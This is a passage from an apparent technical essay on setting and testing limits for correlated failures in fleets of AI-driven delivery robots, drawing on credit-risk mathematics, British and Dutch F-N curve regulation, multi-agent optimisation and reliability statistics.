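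The excluded thresholds matter in practice. If a storm stops each of 1,000 robots with probability 0.1, a threshold of exactly 100 stopped robots would count only about half of all storms, because the rest would stop slightly fewer than 100.

Independent fleets behave very differently. The probability that a share t or more of N independent copies fail, for t above ε, is at most

exp(−N × [t ln(t/ε) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − ε))])

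With ε = 0.001, the chance that 1% or more of the fleet fails is at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for 1,000 copies and 8 × 10⁻⁶² for 10,000, because making the fleet ten times larger raises the bound to the tenth power. In the power-cut fleet, the same chance is 0.001 at both sizes.

Splitting the variance of the failed share shows how little size helps a correlated fleet. van der Burgt (2026), in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution*, derives it for loans, and in the terms used here it is

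Var(K/N) = ε(1 − ε)/N + (1 − 1/N) × Var(p(X))

Only the first part shrinks towards zero as N grows. If the correlation is 0.1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 robots lowers the standard deviation of the failed share from 1.004% to 1.000%. If failures are independent, the same increase lowers it from 0.100% to 0.032%.

Lenders have relied on this limit for decades. *Structured climate financing* (2020) traces it to a 1991 paper by Oldrich Vasicek and notes that it underlies the "Basel II" formula for bank capital, by way of work by Michael Gordy. For the Gaussian copula, the share that fails on the worst day in 1,000 has a closed form:

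Φ((Φ⁻¹(ε) + √r × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − r))

For borrowers with a default probability of 0.001, the Basel rules set r, the correlation between hidden scores, to 0.234, and the formula gives 3.4%. An r of 0.61, which corresponds to a failure correlation of 0.1, gives 14%, or about 140 robots. The limit is accurate enough for most fleets. In van der Burgt's simulations of 2 to 2,000 borrowers, correcting for a finite portfolio mattered only below about 100 borrowers.

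Operators will rarely know p(X) exactly. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* derives bounds for classes of models in which defaults become more likely as a common factor worsens, so an analyst does not have to choose a single model. A simpler method for a trigger table is to repeat the calculation with the highest plausible probability and reach in each row, since the uncertainty does not matter if the result is still acceptable.

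### A risk that does not shrink with fleet size

Nagaraj and Lee's theorem, mentioned in the first section, applies the same reasoning to expected shortfall. They model the harm done by copy i in one window as

Lᵢ = aᵢ × M × B + ξᵢ

B is 1 if a shared shock occurs, which has probability π, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock, and aᵢ is how strongly it affects copy i. The average of the aᵢ approaches 1 as the fleet grows. ξᵢ is copy i's own harm. The ξᵢ are independent of one another and of the shock, and all have the same distribution, with mean μ and finite variance.

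Let s be the worst fraction of days that the expected shortfall covers, and suppose that the shock is no more common than that, so π ≤ s. Nagaraj and Lee prove that as the fleet grows,

expected shortfall of the average harm per copy → μ + Mπ/s

The expected harm per copy approaches μ + Mπ, which is always lower if shocks occur at all and s is less than 1.

The proof has three steps:

1. By the law of large numbers, the copies' own harms average out to μ. The average harm per copy therefore approaches μ + M × B, which can take only two values.
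2. If two harms differ by a small amount on average, their expected shortfalls differ by at most that amount divided by s. The expected shortfall of the fleet's average harm must therefore approach that of μ + M × B.
3. Because π ≤ s, the worst fraction s of days includes every shock. Shocks make up π/s of those days and add M each time, so the average over them is μ + Mπ/s.

In the power-cut fleet, a shock that stops every robot (M = 1) occurs with probability 0.001 per day, and there are no local failures. The formula gives an expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days of 0.001 / 0.01 = 10% of the fleet, as in the first section, while the mean over all days is 0.1%. If shocks came on 2% of days instead, every day in the worst 1% would have a shock, and the expected shortfall would be the whole fleet.

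Nagaraj and Lee also cover a shock that reaches only part of the fleet. If it reaches half of the robots and stops each of those with probability 0.6, the limit in the example falls to 0.5 × 0.6 × 10% = 3% of the fleet, again regardless of the fleet's size.

Copies that react to one another can increase the harm. In another version of the model, each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to its own. This multiplies the expected shortfall by 1/(1 − λ), which doubles it when λ is 0.5. Without a shared shock, this reaction still raises the average harm, but in a large fleet it does not make some days worse than others unless λ rises under stress, as in the case in the previous section.

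Nagaraj and Lee describe the theorem as the fleet version of Vasicek and Gordy's results for loans. They checked it by simulating fleets of up to 2,048 agents and got an expected shortfall of 0.752, close to the predicted 0.750. The result confirms the mathematics, but the inputs were illustrative. An operator needs π to apply the theorem, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that a fleet's entire history may contain one fleet-wide failure or none.

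Expected shortfall also differs from P(K ≥ k) in its worst case. De Vecchi and colleagues note that, for losses with the same distribution, no dependence gives a higher expected shortfall than complete dependence. For the 1,000 robots, the ceiling over the worst 1% of days is Nε/s = 100 robots. The power-cut fleet reaches it, and so does the random-100 fleet, because all the failures in both fall within the worst 1% of days. An operator who calculated only the expected shortfall could not tell them apart, although one loses 100 robots at a time and the other all 1,000. (The next section discusses which number to limit.)

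### A fleet with three kinds of scenario

Most fleets face a mixture of risks. Suppose the 1,000 robots are split across five cities, in groups of 400, 300, 200, 60 and 40, and face three scenarios.

| Scenario | Chance per day | Robots that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Global: a bad command from the cloud platform | 0.0001 | all 1,000 |
| Regional: a blackout | 0.0004 in each city, independently | all in that city |
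| Local: a broken modem | 0.0005 for each robot, independently | 1 |

A given robot stops with probability of about 0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0005 = 0.001, so the fleet uses its whole per-copy limit.

Every robot keeps running if there is no bad command, no blackout in any city and no broken modem, so the chance that at least one stops is 1 − 0.9999 × 0.9996⁵ × 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.39.

Broken modems add very little to the probability of ten or more failures. The number that break in a day approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5, so the probability that ten or more break is about 2 in 10 billion. *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization* (2021) notes that the error of this approximation is small when each probability is small. A blackout in any of the five cities stops at least 40 robots, and the probability of a blackout in at least one city is about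 0.002. Adding the global scenario brings the total probability of ten or more failures to 0.0021.

Only the three largest cities have 100 or more robots, so blackouts add about 3 × 0.0004 = 0.0012 to the chance of 100 or more failures, which brings the total to 0.0013. Blackouts in both small cities on the same day would also stop 100 robots, but the chance of that is less than 1 in 6 million. Only the global scenario matters for the chance that all 1,000 robots fail.

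| Robots that stop in one day | Probability | Return period | If all failures were independent | Ceiling for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.39 | 2.5 days | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 0.0021 | 1.3 years | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| 100 or more | 0.0013 | 2.1 years | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ | 0.01 |
| All 1,000 | 0.0001 | 27 years | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.001 |

The *return period* is the average time between such days, which is 1 divided by the daily probability. The failure can happen much sooner than this average. For example, a failure with a return period of 27 years has a 17% chance of happening within any five years.

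Each row depends mainly on one or two inputs. If the chance of a bad command is really 0.0003, the return period for losing the whole fleet falls from 27 years to 9, but the first row barely changes. The operator can check the modem figure against a few months of records, whereas the figure for bad commands may be little more than a judgement, so the most serious row is also the least certain.

#### Growing tenfold

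The operator could reach 10,000 robots by putting ten times as many in each of the five cities, or by expanding to 50 cities, ten of each size. Either way, the daily probability of each scenario and each robot's failure probability of 0.001 stay the same.

| Return period | 1,000 robots, 5 cities | 10,000 robots, same 5 cities | 10,000 robots, 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more stop | 2.5 days | 1 day | 1 day |
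| 10 or more | 1.3 years | 30 days | 20 days |
| 100 or more | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 83 days |
| 1,000 or more | 27 years | 2.1 years | 27 years |
| All 10,000 | – | 27 years | 27 years |

In the same five cities, the large fleet is as likely to lose a tenth of its robots in a day (1,000 failures) as the small one (100 failures), as the large-fleet limit predicts. Only the local failures average out as the fleet grows, which lowers the chance that at least 0.1% of the fleet stops (one robot in the small fleet, ten in the large one) from 0.39 to 0.034.

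With 50 cities, a blackout stops a smaller share of the fleet, so the company still loses 1,000 robots in a day only once every 27 years on average. But more cities also mean more blackouts, so 100 or more robots fail on the same day once every 83 days instead of once every 2.1 years. If the company has one national recovery crew that can handle 99 robots, expanding to 50 cities is worse than adding robots to the original cities. If each city has its own crew, expanding may be better.

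Neither expansion changes how often the whole fleet stops, but 10,000 robots now stop on each of those days. On the worst 1% of days, an average of 53 robots stop in the original fleet, or 5.3%. In the larger fleet in the same five cities, about 510 stop, or 5.1%, and adding more robots there would never bring the share below 5%. With 50 cities, the share is about 4%. Each blackout stops a smaller share of the fleet, but blackouts happen more often, with at least one city having one on about 2% of days.

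## Writing a limit on the joint outcome

An operator who can calculate how many copies may fail together must still choose which number to limit. A *joint limit* applies to the distribution of the failure count K, not to each copy's failure probability. Developers will optimise against whatever number the limit uses, so a bad choice can make matters worse. The table compares five candidate numbers for the two fleets in the first section, where each of 1,000 robots stops with probability 0.001 per day.

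| Number to limit | Independent failures | One shared scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure count per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that any robot stops | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| Chance that 100 or more stop | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ | 0.001 |
| Average count on the worst 1% of days | 4.4 | 100 |
| Share of the fleet that stops in a power cut | about 0.1% | 100% |

### What each limit misses

A limit on the expected number of copies that fail adds nothing to the per-copy limit, because that number is the sum of the copies' failure probabilities. The developer would still ignore whichever scenarios save the most per unit of probability.

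#### The any-failure trap

Limiting the chance that any robot stops favours fleets whose robots fail together, even though it sounds stricter. A city that capped this chance at 0.001 per day would reject the fleet with broken modems, which has at least one stopped robot on 63% of days, and approve the fleet whose robots all stop at once.

A developer would respond by replacing local failures with shared ones. A local fault that affects each robot with a daily probability of 0.0005 stops at least one of the 1,000 robots on 39% of days. A flood with a daily probability of 0.0004 adds only 0.0004 to the chance of any failure that day, however many robots it stops.

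In one version of the four-scenario example, skipping preparation saves 2 cents for the blackout, 3 for the flood, 5 for the sensor fault and 9 for the blockage. Under the per-copy limit, the developer ignores the two local faults, the sensor fault and the blockage. This saves 14 cents per robot per day, and the failures stay scattered. If the city also limits the probability of any failure to 0.001, the developer has to prepare for both local faults and can save the most by ignoring the blackout and the flood, which saves 5 cents. The developer loses 9 cents per robot per day and the expected number of failures is still one per day, but now the whole fleet fails at once.

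An any-failure limit makes sense when a single failure does almost all the harm. For example, if 1,000 software agents hold the same secret key, any leak after the first adds little harm.

#### One threshold or several

A limit of the form P(K ≥ k) ≤ δ avoids that problem if k is well above the number of failures on an ordinary day. But it doesn't restrict failures of fewer than k copies. On its own, P(K ≥ 100) ≤ 0.0001 would allow local faults to stop about 60 robots every day, so the per-copy limit is still needed.

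It also doesn't measure how far K exceeds k. If an earthquake has a daily probability below 0.0001 and nothing else uses up the allowance, the developer can meet the limit with all 1,000 robots unprepared, and gains nothing under it by preparing 800 of them. Basak and Shapiro's investors similarly leave themselves uninsured in the worst states of the market.

Setting several thresholds leaves less room for this. A city might allow 10 or more stopped robots on one day a year, 100 or more on one day in 10,000, and all 1,000 on one day in 100,000. The five-city fleet in the previous section has daily probabilities of 0.0021, 0.0013 and 0.0001 for these outcomes. It would meet the limit for 10 robots, but its probabilities for the other two outcomes are at least ten times the limit. A developer can still design a fleet so that a bad day stops 99 robots instead of 100, but closely spaced thresholds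 reduce the benefit of doing so.

#### Expected shortfall

A limit on expected shortfall replaces the thresholds with an average over the worst days. For rare shared scenarios, it works like a second risk budget. A scenario with probability p that stops n robots adds about pn/0.01 to the average over the worst 1% of days, so the blackout adds 60 robots and the flood adds 40. If the developer ignores only the two local faults, the average is 4.4 robots. Like Basak and Shapiro's cap on expected loss, this limit gives the developer a reason to make a failure smaller even when preventing it is too expensive.

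However, very rare disasters hardly affect the average. A fleet-wide stop with a daily probability of 0.00001 adds only one robot to the average, so a developer would accept that risk for a small saving. Averaging over the worst 0.01% of days instead would raise that figure to 100 robots, but the estimate would then depend on days that almost nobody has observed.

#### A cap within each shared scenario

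The city could also list the shared scenarios and require that at most 5% of the fleet stop in any of them. This cap does not depend on how likely each scenario is, so it still works if the simulator gives blackouts a sixth of their true probability. It does not cover scenarios missing from the list, and it can force a developer to spend heavily on preparing for events that will almost never happen.

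A developer can also exploit a vague list. Suppose one entry is "storm", and one storm in 20 is severe. A policy that stops every robot in severe storms and none in milder ones has an average failure probability of 5% across storms. It meets the cap even though the whole fleet stops together in every severe storm. The list therefore has to describe each scenario in enough detail that the robots' remaining failures within it are nearly independent.

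### The four scenarios under a joint limit

The original savings per robot per day are 9 cents for ignoring the blackout, 5 for the flood, 3 for the sensor fault and 2 for the blockage. A developer with only a per-copy limit of 0.001 ignores the blackout and the flood and saves 14 cents. The developer then adds the joint limit P(K ≥ 100) ≤ 0.0001 per day.

The blackout has a probability of 0.0006 and the flood 0.0004. Either would stop all 1,000 robots, so the developer has to prepare for both. The two local faults together use up exactly the per-copy limit and almost never stop 100 robots on one day. Ignoring them saves 5 cents. The joint limit costs 9 cents more per robot per day, or $90 a day for the fleet.

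A looser limit costs less, though the price does not rise evenly.

| Allowed daily chance of 100 or more stops | Scenarios left unhandled | Saving (cents) | Price of the joint limit (cents) | Expected failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | blackout, flood | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0006 | blackout | 9 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.0004 | flood, sensor fault | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 0.0001 | sensor fault, blockage | 5 | 9 | 1 |

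A city that has settled on 0.0006 could get 0.0004 for one more cent per robot, although the expected number of failures would rise. It makes sense to ask the developer for a table like this before choosing δ.

These figures assume that the developer prepares every robot in the same way. Suppose instead that it leaves 95 robots unprepared for the blackout and the flood, and the other 905 unprepared for the local faults. On one day in 1,000, the 95 robots stop together, along with about one of the others on average. The total almost never reaches 100, so the fleet meets the limit, and the average saving rises from 5 to 5.9 cents. Nobody is worse off if the city can cope with 99 stopped robots, but if it chose 100 only because it is a round number, it should have chosen a lower limit.

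The limit has to specify what counts as a failure, the time window and what information the probability uses. One version is: "Given each morning's forecast, the chance that 100 or more robots stop in the road for over ten minutes that day must not exceed 0.0001." Without the reference to the forecast, a developer could meet the limit on average over a year and still send an unprepared fleet out on a day with a flood warning.

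### F-N curves in British and Dutch regulation

Regulators of chemical plants have set limits on joint outcomes for decades. They use an *F-N curve*, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. A limit drawn on this graph sets a maximum frequency for each N.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has criteria for both individual and joint risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public at 1 in 10,000 per year, which corresponds to a per-copy limit. For a single major industrial site, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE adds that the individual limits rarely decide a case, because hazards that put individuals at such high risk also cause wider public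 concern, which often matters more.

The figure for 50 deaths came from a political decision. Studies had estimated the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, Parliament discussed them, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and warns that this one may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. A city therefore has no reason to copy the number for its robots, but it could copy the method by starting from a level of disruption it has already knowingly accepted.

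#### The dispute over large accidents

Applying the criterion to other numbers of deaths requires choosing a slope for the line. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumes a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare. The Dutch guideline had a slope of −2, so such an accident had to be a hundred times as rare. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, gives the guideline's value for 1,000 or more deaths as 10⁻⁹ per year in *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026). The Flemish government (Vlaamse overheid) uses a line through the same point, F = 10⁻³/N², in its guidance on permits.

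| Deaths in one accident | British criterion with a slope of −1 | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years |

The two columns differ in status as well as slope. The British line marks the upper edge of what is tolerable. The Dutch line was an "orientation value". Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) explains that it was never a hard legal limit and that municipalities had some freedom in applying it.

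With a slope of −1, accidents of every size on the line contribute the same expected number of deaths per year. An accident with 1,000 deaths is allowed to contribute only a hundredth as much as one with ten if the slope is −2. The steeper line therefore reflects an aversion to large accidents beyond the number of people they kill.

British officials disagreed about this aversion. The withdrawn guidance reports that research had questioned it, and tells inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. But legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that decisions about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In practice the criterion had little effect, because HSE did not require companies to reduce purely societal risks and only encouraged them to adopt cheap measures.

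#### Why the Dutch dropped the curve

The Dutch government stopped requiring the curve when new environmental rules came into force in 2024. An evaluation had found that the curve did not match how officials and residents thought about risk, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. Part of the reason, according to a report for the Dutch environment ministry (Ministerie van VROM), is that the curve is neither a single number nor a line on a map.

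The rules now centre on "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. This is closer to a cap within each shared scenario, because it focuses on the effects of an accident. But *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that authorities must still consider the chance that ten or more people die, and the province of South Holland's 2024 guide, *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18*, still compares new developments with the orientation value.

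Starting the line at ten, as is done for deaths, is a sensible precaution for fleets too. Suppose a city sets the limit P(K ≥ k) ≤ 0.01/k for its 1,000 robots, which gives 0.0001 at k = 100. If the limit starts at k = 1, at least one robot may stop on only 1% of days, which brings back the problem of limiting any failure at all. If it starts at k = 10, a fleet with independent failures meets it easily.

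The Dutch experience also shows that a limit needs an agreed method of calculation. RIVM recounts that in 2001, consultancies still reached different results for the same kind of analysis despite using a common handbook. The government later prescribed one computer program and fixed many of the inputs, including failure frequencies. Two verifiers using different simulators could likewise reach different results for the same robot fleet.

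### The objection from equal expected harm

A critic of joint limits can argue that a stopped robot does the same harm no matter how many others stop that day. If so, two fleets with the same expected number of failures should be treated the same, and money spent on spreading failures out would be better spent on preventing them.

The four-scenario example illustrates this objection. Under the joint limit of 0.0001, the developer saves 5 cents by ignoring the two local faults, and an average of one robot stops per day. The developer could have saved the same 5 cents by preparing for everything except the flood, and an average of 0.4 robots would have stopped per day. Over 2,500 days, there are about 2,500 scattered stops under the joint limit, compared with 1,000 under the alternative, all in one flood. In this case, the joint limit is worth having only if 1,000 stops on one day are worse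 than 2,500 scattered ones.

Whether they are worse depends partly on emergency capacity. Suppose each stopped robot blocks a street until a crew removes it, and the crew can remove ten a day. If each scattered stop blocks one street for a day, the total is 2,500 street-days. After the flood, the crew would need 100 days to clear the streets, and the total would be 50,500 street-days, about 20 times as many. If the city could remove 250 robots a day, the flood would also cause 2,500 street-days. With more capacity than that, the flood would block streets for less time in total than the scattered stops, and the critic would be right.

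Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures when people depend on having alternatives. Suppose an ambulance can take any of three routes to a hospital, and stopped robots block each route independently. If each route is blocked 10% of the time, one ambulance in 1,000 has no way through. If each is blocked five times as often, or 50% of the time, one in eight has no way through, which is 125 times as many.

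An operator also cannot recover from some losses. Suppose it pays $100 in compensation for every stopped robot and has $50,000 in reserve. Scattered stops cost it about $100 a day, which it can pay from its income. A fleet-wide stop costs $100,000, so the operator goes bankrupt with half of the claims unpaid. Later years without trouble would have offset the loss on average, but the company no longer exists to earn that money. Nagaraj and Lee add that monitoring cannot make up for missing prevention if an agent's action is irreversible and no one can intercept it. In their model, the chance of such an event depends only on measures taken in advance.

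The objection holds when harm is proportional to the number of failures and people can recover from it. If 1,000 parcels arrive a day late, it makes little difference whether the delays all happen on one day or are spread over three years. The objection also holds when the estimate of harm already includes overloaded crews, stranded ambulances and bankruptcies, because adding a penalty for large failures would count the same harm twice.

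Ideally, a city would estimate the total harm from 10, 100 and 1,000 robots stopping at once and choose the limit that minimizes expected harm plus cost. It would not need to give large failures extra weight. But few cities have had even 100 robots stop at once, so estimates for the largest failures will be the least reliable. A joint limit is a reasonable precaution when harm might rise steeply with the number of stopped robots and nobody yet knows how steeply.

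### Joint guarantees in multi-agent optimisation

Once a city sets a limit, a developer has to find a policy that provably meets it. Control engineers face a similar problem when several agents must all satisfy their constraints under the same uncertain conditions.

#### Union bounds

The simplest method, the *union bound*, adds up the agents' failure probabilities. The chance that at least one agent fails cannot exceed this sum, however the failures depend on one another. For 1,000 robots with a limit of 0.001 each, the sum is 1, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing at most a 0.001 chance of any failure this way requires a limit of one in a million per robot. The scenario approach would then need about 8 million sampled days instead of the 7,992 mentioned earlier.

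The ceiling Nε/k from the previous section gives a similar guarantee for larger counts. With a per-copy limit of 0.00001, the probability that 100 or more of the 1,000 robots stop is at most 0.0001. The developer can use this limit without knowing how the copies' failures are related. But in the four-scenario example, because it wouldn't know which failures are local, it would have to prepare for all four scenarios and give up 14 cents instead of 9.

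#### Common scenario sets

Margellos, Falsone and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed constrained optimization and consensus in uncertain networks via proximal minimization*, studied agents that must agree on one decision while each has its own constraints. For example, ten cities might choose one robot policy together, each with its own safety rules. The agents test the decision against randomly sampled conditions, and the question is how likely the decision is to break at least one agent's constraints under new conditions.

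If all the agents use the same samples, the guarantee does not get weaker as more agents join, because each sample tests the decision against every agent's constraints at once. If each agent keeps its samples private, the simple method is to calculate a bound for each agent and add the bounds, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

Margellos and colleagues improved on the simple sum. Only a limited number of samples can actually determine the final decision, and the simple method assumes the worst case for every agent at once, which is impossible. In their numerical example, each agent has 4,500 samples, at most 50 samples in total determine the decision, and the required confidence is 99.999%. Their formulas give these upper bounds on the chance of breaking any constraint:

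| Number of agents | Common samples | Private samples, simple sum | Private samples, improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 62% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 6% | over 100% | over 100% |

For a fleet of 1,000, only the common samples give a useful guarantee. Agents then have to share their data, which takes more communication and may reveal private information. Sharing also makes rare scenarios less likely to be missed. If ten companies each draw 1,000 simulated days, each has a 55% chance of drawing no blackout. If they pool all 10,000 days, the chance that the pool contains none is about 0.25%. Pooling any number of days would not help if the simulator leaves out blackouts.

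The guarantee concerns the chance of breaking any constraint. If each constraint requires one particular robot to keep moving, the guarantee amounts to an any-failure limit and has the same problem. A constraint such as "fewer than 100 robots stop in this city" avoids this. The theorems also require the problem to be convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. Neural network policies generally do not meet this requirement, so for them the result can guide how to organise the sampling but does not prove anything about the trained model.

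#### Systemic risk measures

A *systemic risk measure* assigns one number to the risk of a whole group. Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, distinguish two ways to construct one. An analyst can combine the outcomes of all the units in each scenario and then measure the risk of the total, as with the expected shortfall of K. Or each unit can measure its own risk and report only that number, and the analyst combines the numbers.

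Reporting only risk numbers keeps each unit's data confidential. It also lets a planner choose a rule that gives extra weight to the units at greatest risk, so that no unit is sacrificed to improve the overall figure. Almen and Dentcheva applied this approach to disaster relief, where a central authority distributes supplies and each area manages its own share.

However, the numbers contain no information about dependence between failures. Every robot in the modem and power-cut fleets has the same failure probability and so reports the same risk, which means no way of combining the reports can tell the fleets apart. For example, each robot's expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days is 0.1 failures. These add up to 100 for both fleets, which is correct for the power-cut fleet but more than 20 times too high for the modem fleet, where the true figure is 4.4. A regulator who wants to give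 operators credit for keeping failures local has to see outcomes scenario by scenario.

The exact joint risk can also be hard to compute when agents influence one another. In *Time-Delay Origins of Fundamental Tradeoffs*, Somarakis, Ghaedsharaf and Motee (2018) found it nearly impossible to obtain explicit formulas for joint risk in the networks they studied, so they calculated upper and lower bounds from the individual risks.

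### Fleets with several operators

A joint limit is hardest to impose when no single company runs the whole fleet. Suppose ten companies in one city each run 100 robots on the same developer's policy. A blackout stops all 1,000 robots, but each company sees only its own 100 stop.

The city could divide its limit among the ten companies. If 100 or more robots stop across the city, at least one company must have ten or more stopped robots. By the union bound, the city can guarantee P(K ≥ 100) ≤ 0.0001 by requiring each company to keep the chance of ten or more stops in its own fleet below 0.00001. The companies do not have to share any data. But if they all fail in the same scenarios, as companies with the same policy probably will, this requirement is ten times as strict as necessary.

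A cap within each shared scenario is easier to divide among companies. If each company has to ensure that no more than nine of its robots stop in a blackout, no more than 90 will stop across the city. The companies and the city don't need to agree on how likely a blackout is.

Someone also has to track the combined risk. Dutch policy in the 1980s limited a person's yearly risk of death from major accidents to 1 in a million for each hazardous activity and 1 in 100,000 for all of them together. RIVM reports that officials assumed nobody was exposed to more than ten sources and checked only the limit for single activities. Later rules dropped the combined limit. A city that approves robot companies one at a time could also fail to track their combined risk.

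The developer of a shared policy is in a good position to prevent simultaneous failures, since it knows who uses the policy and can change it for everyone. A city or state can make a joint limit a condition of its permits, but it needs figures from every company. After the San Francisco blackout, regulators had to wait three weeks to learn how many of one company's cars had stalled.

Companies are unlikely to solve the problem voluntarily. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, each firm spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others, and the shortfall grows the further an attack can spread. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single AI model before problems occur. They present this as their own view, not Federal Reserve policy.

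In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), Meng and Chen of New York University note that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund have all raised concerns about AI systems making firms behave alike. They propose stress tests that expose many financial firms' models to a common shock, and extra capital requirements for firms whose models are highly correlated. They also tentatively suggest a correlation ceiling of 0.5 for the most important institutions.

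In their simulations, a diversity requirement with this ceiling helped only modestly. Limiting how far institutions rely on AI instead of human judgment reduced market volatility by 26%, more than any other single measure they tried. Their ceiling applies to the correlation between trading signals. A similar ceiling on failure correlation would be a poor limit on the joint outcome, because a developer could meet it by adding local failures. In the power-cut fleet, modem faults halved the correlation without making power cuts any less harmful.

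The transport proposals of 2026 come closer to capping how many cars may stop together in a single scenario. China's draft standard for driverless cars covers lost connections and failed remote assistance, which can affect every car at once. But as described, neither that standard nor the emergency plans that San Francisco's transport agency requested set a number. A state could set one in each company's permit, as a cap for blackouts and network failures, and lower the cap whenever it approved another company.

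## Testing whether a fleet meets its joint limit

Suppose the 1,000 delivery robots run for 30 days and none of them stops in the road. Those 30,000 robot-days without a failure cover only 30 days of weather, power and network conditions, so they are weaker evidence that each robot meets its limit of 0.001 than they appear to be. If there was no blackout in that month, the operator can't tell from this record what the robots would do in one.

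How much a month without failures shows about a fleet depends on how the robots' failures are related. Each fleet below just meets the limit, with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 per robot per day.

| Fleet of 1,000 robots | Chance of 30 days without a failure |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Beta-binomial with a correlation of 0.1 | 28% |
| Failures only in power cuts | 97% |

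If failures are independent, a month without failures shows that the robots are much safer than the limit requires, but in the power-cut fleet we would expect one anyway.

### Effective sample size and the zero-event rule

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the correlated ones. If m copies run on the same day, the variance of the share that fails is ε(1 − ε)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For n independent copies it would be ε(1 − ε)/n. The two are equal when

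n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A fleet of 1,000 robots with a failure correlation (ρ) of 0.1 provides about as much evidence per day as 10 independent robots, so a month of data is equivalent to about 300 independent robot-days. Adding robots barely helps, because the effective number of independent robots can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here and 1 if ρ is 1.

Statisticians use the *zero-event rule* to turn a record with no failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. If an event has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without the event, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299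 trials without a failure.

For the month without failures, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.0001 per robot per day if failures are independent, 0.01 if ρ is 0.1, and 0.1 if ρ is 1. Only the first bound is below the limit of 0.001. A reviewer cannot estimate ρ from a record without failures, and so should assume it is 1 unless the operator has other evidence.

Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for these clusters. If the results within each cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as a single observation. But these standard errors are zero when every result is the same, as in a record without failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on clustered data, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals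 with the right coverage at every sample size.

### Why waiting for failures does not work

A joint limit is even harder to test by experience. Suppose the city allows at most a 0.0001 probability that 100 or more robots stop on any given day. Each day gives one observation, however many robots are running. Showing that the limit holds would take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without such a day. Even a fleet with half the permitted rate would have a 78% chance of at least one such day in that time, and the operator would then need about 47,000 days in total.

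Kaur looks at how far a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose the probability of a bad day is either 0.0001 or 0.0002. Thirty clean days shift the odds by 0.3% towards the lower rate, while one bad day doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate.

The days may not be independent either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined software that passes every test. They used a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain, where a safety system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. If test results are strongly correlated, software slightly worse than this target can have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

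Salako and Zhao also calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor should have in the software if they think there is a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run can be a sign that the tests are too easy or that the method for detecting failures does not work. For the robots, a long clean run could result from a mild season or from a log that records a stop only when a customer complains.

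### Estimating frequency and response separately

A more practical approach is to estimate how often each shared scenario occurs and how the fleet would respond to it, then multiply the two. Power companies and weather services have decades of records for the first estimate. For the second, the operator can simulate hundreds of blackouts instead of waiting years for each one.

Aviation engineers test collision-avoidance systems in a similar way, combining a statistical model of how aircraft meet with simulations of what the system does in each encounter (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

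The simulation has to run all the copies together, because a robot simulated alone would never face a queue for remote assistants like the one that held up Waymo's cars in San Francisco. The robots should share the same assistants, phone network, chargers and streets. Each run should also vary the time of day and the extent and length of the blackout. A run with 1,000 robots counts as one trial because they all face the same conditions.

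#### A worked example

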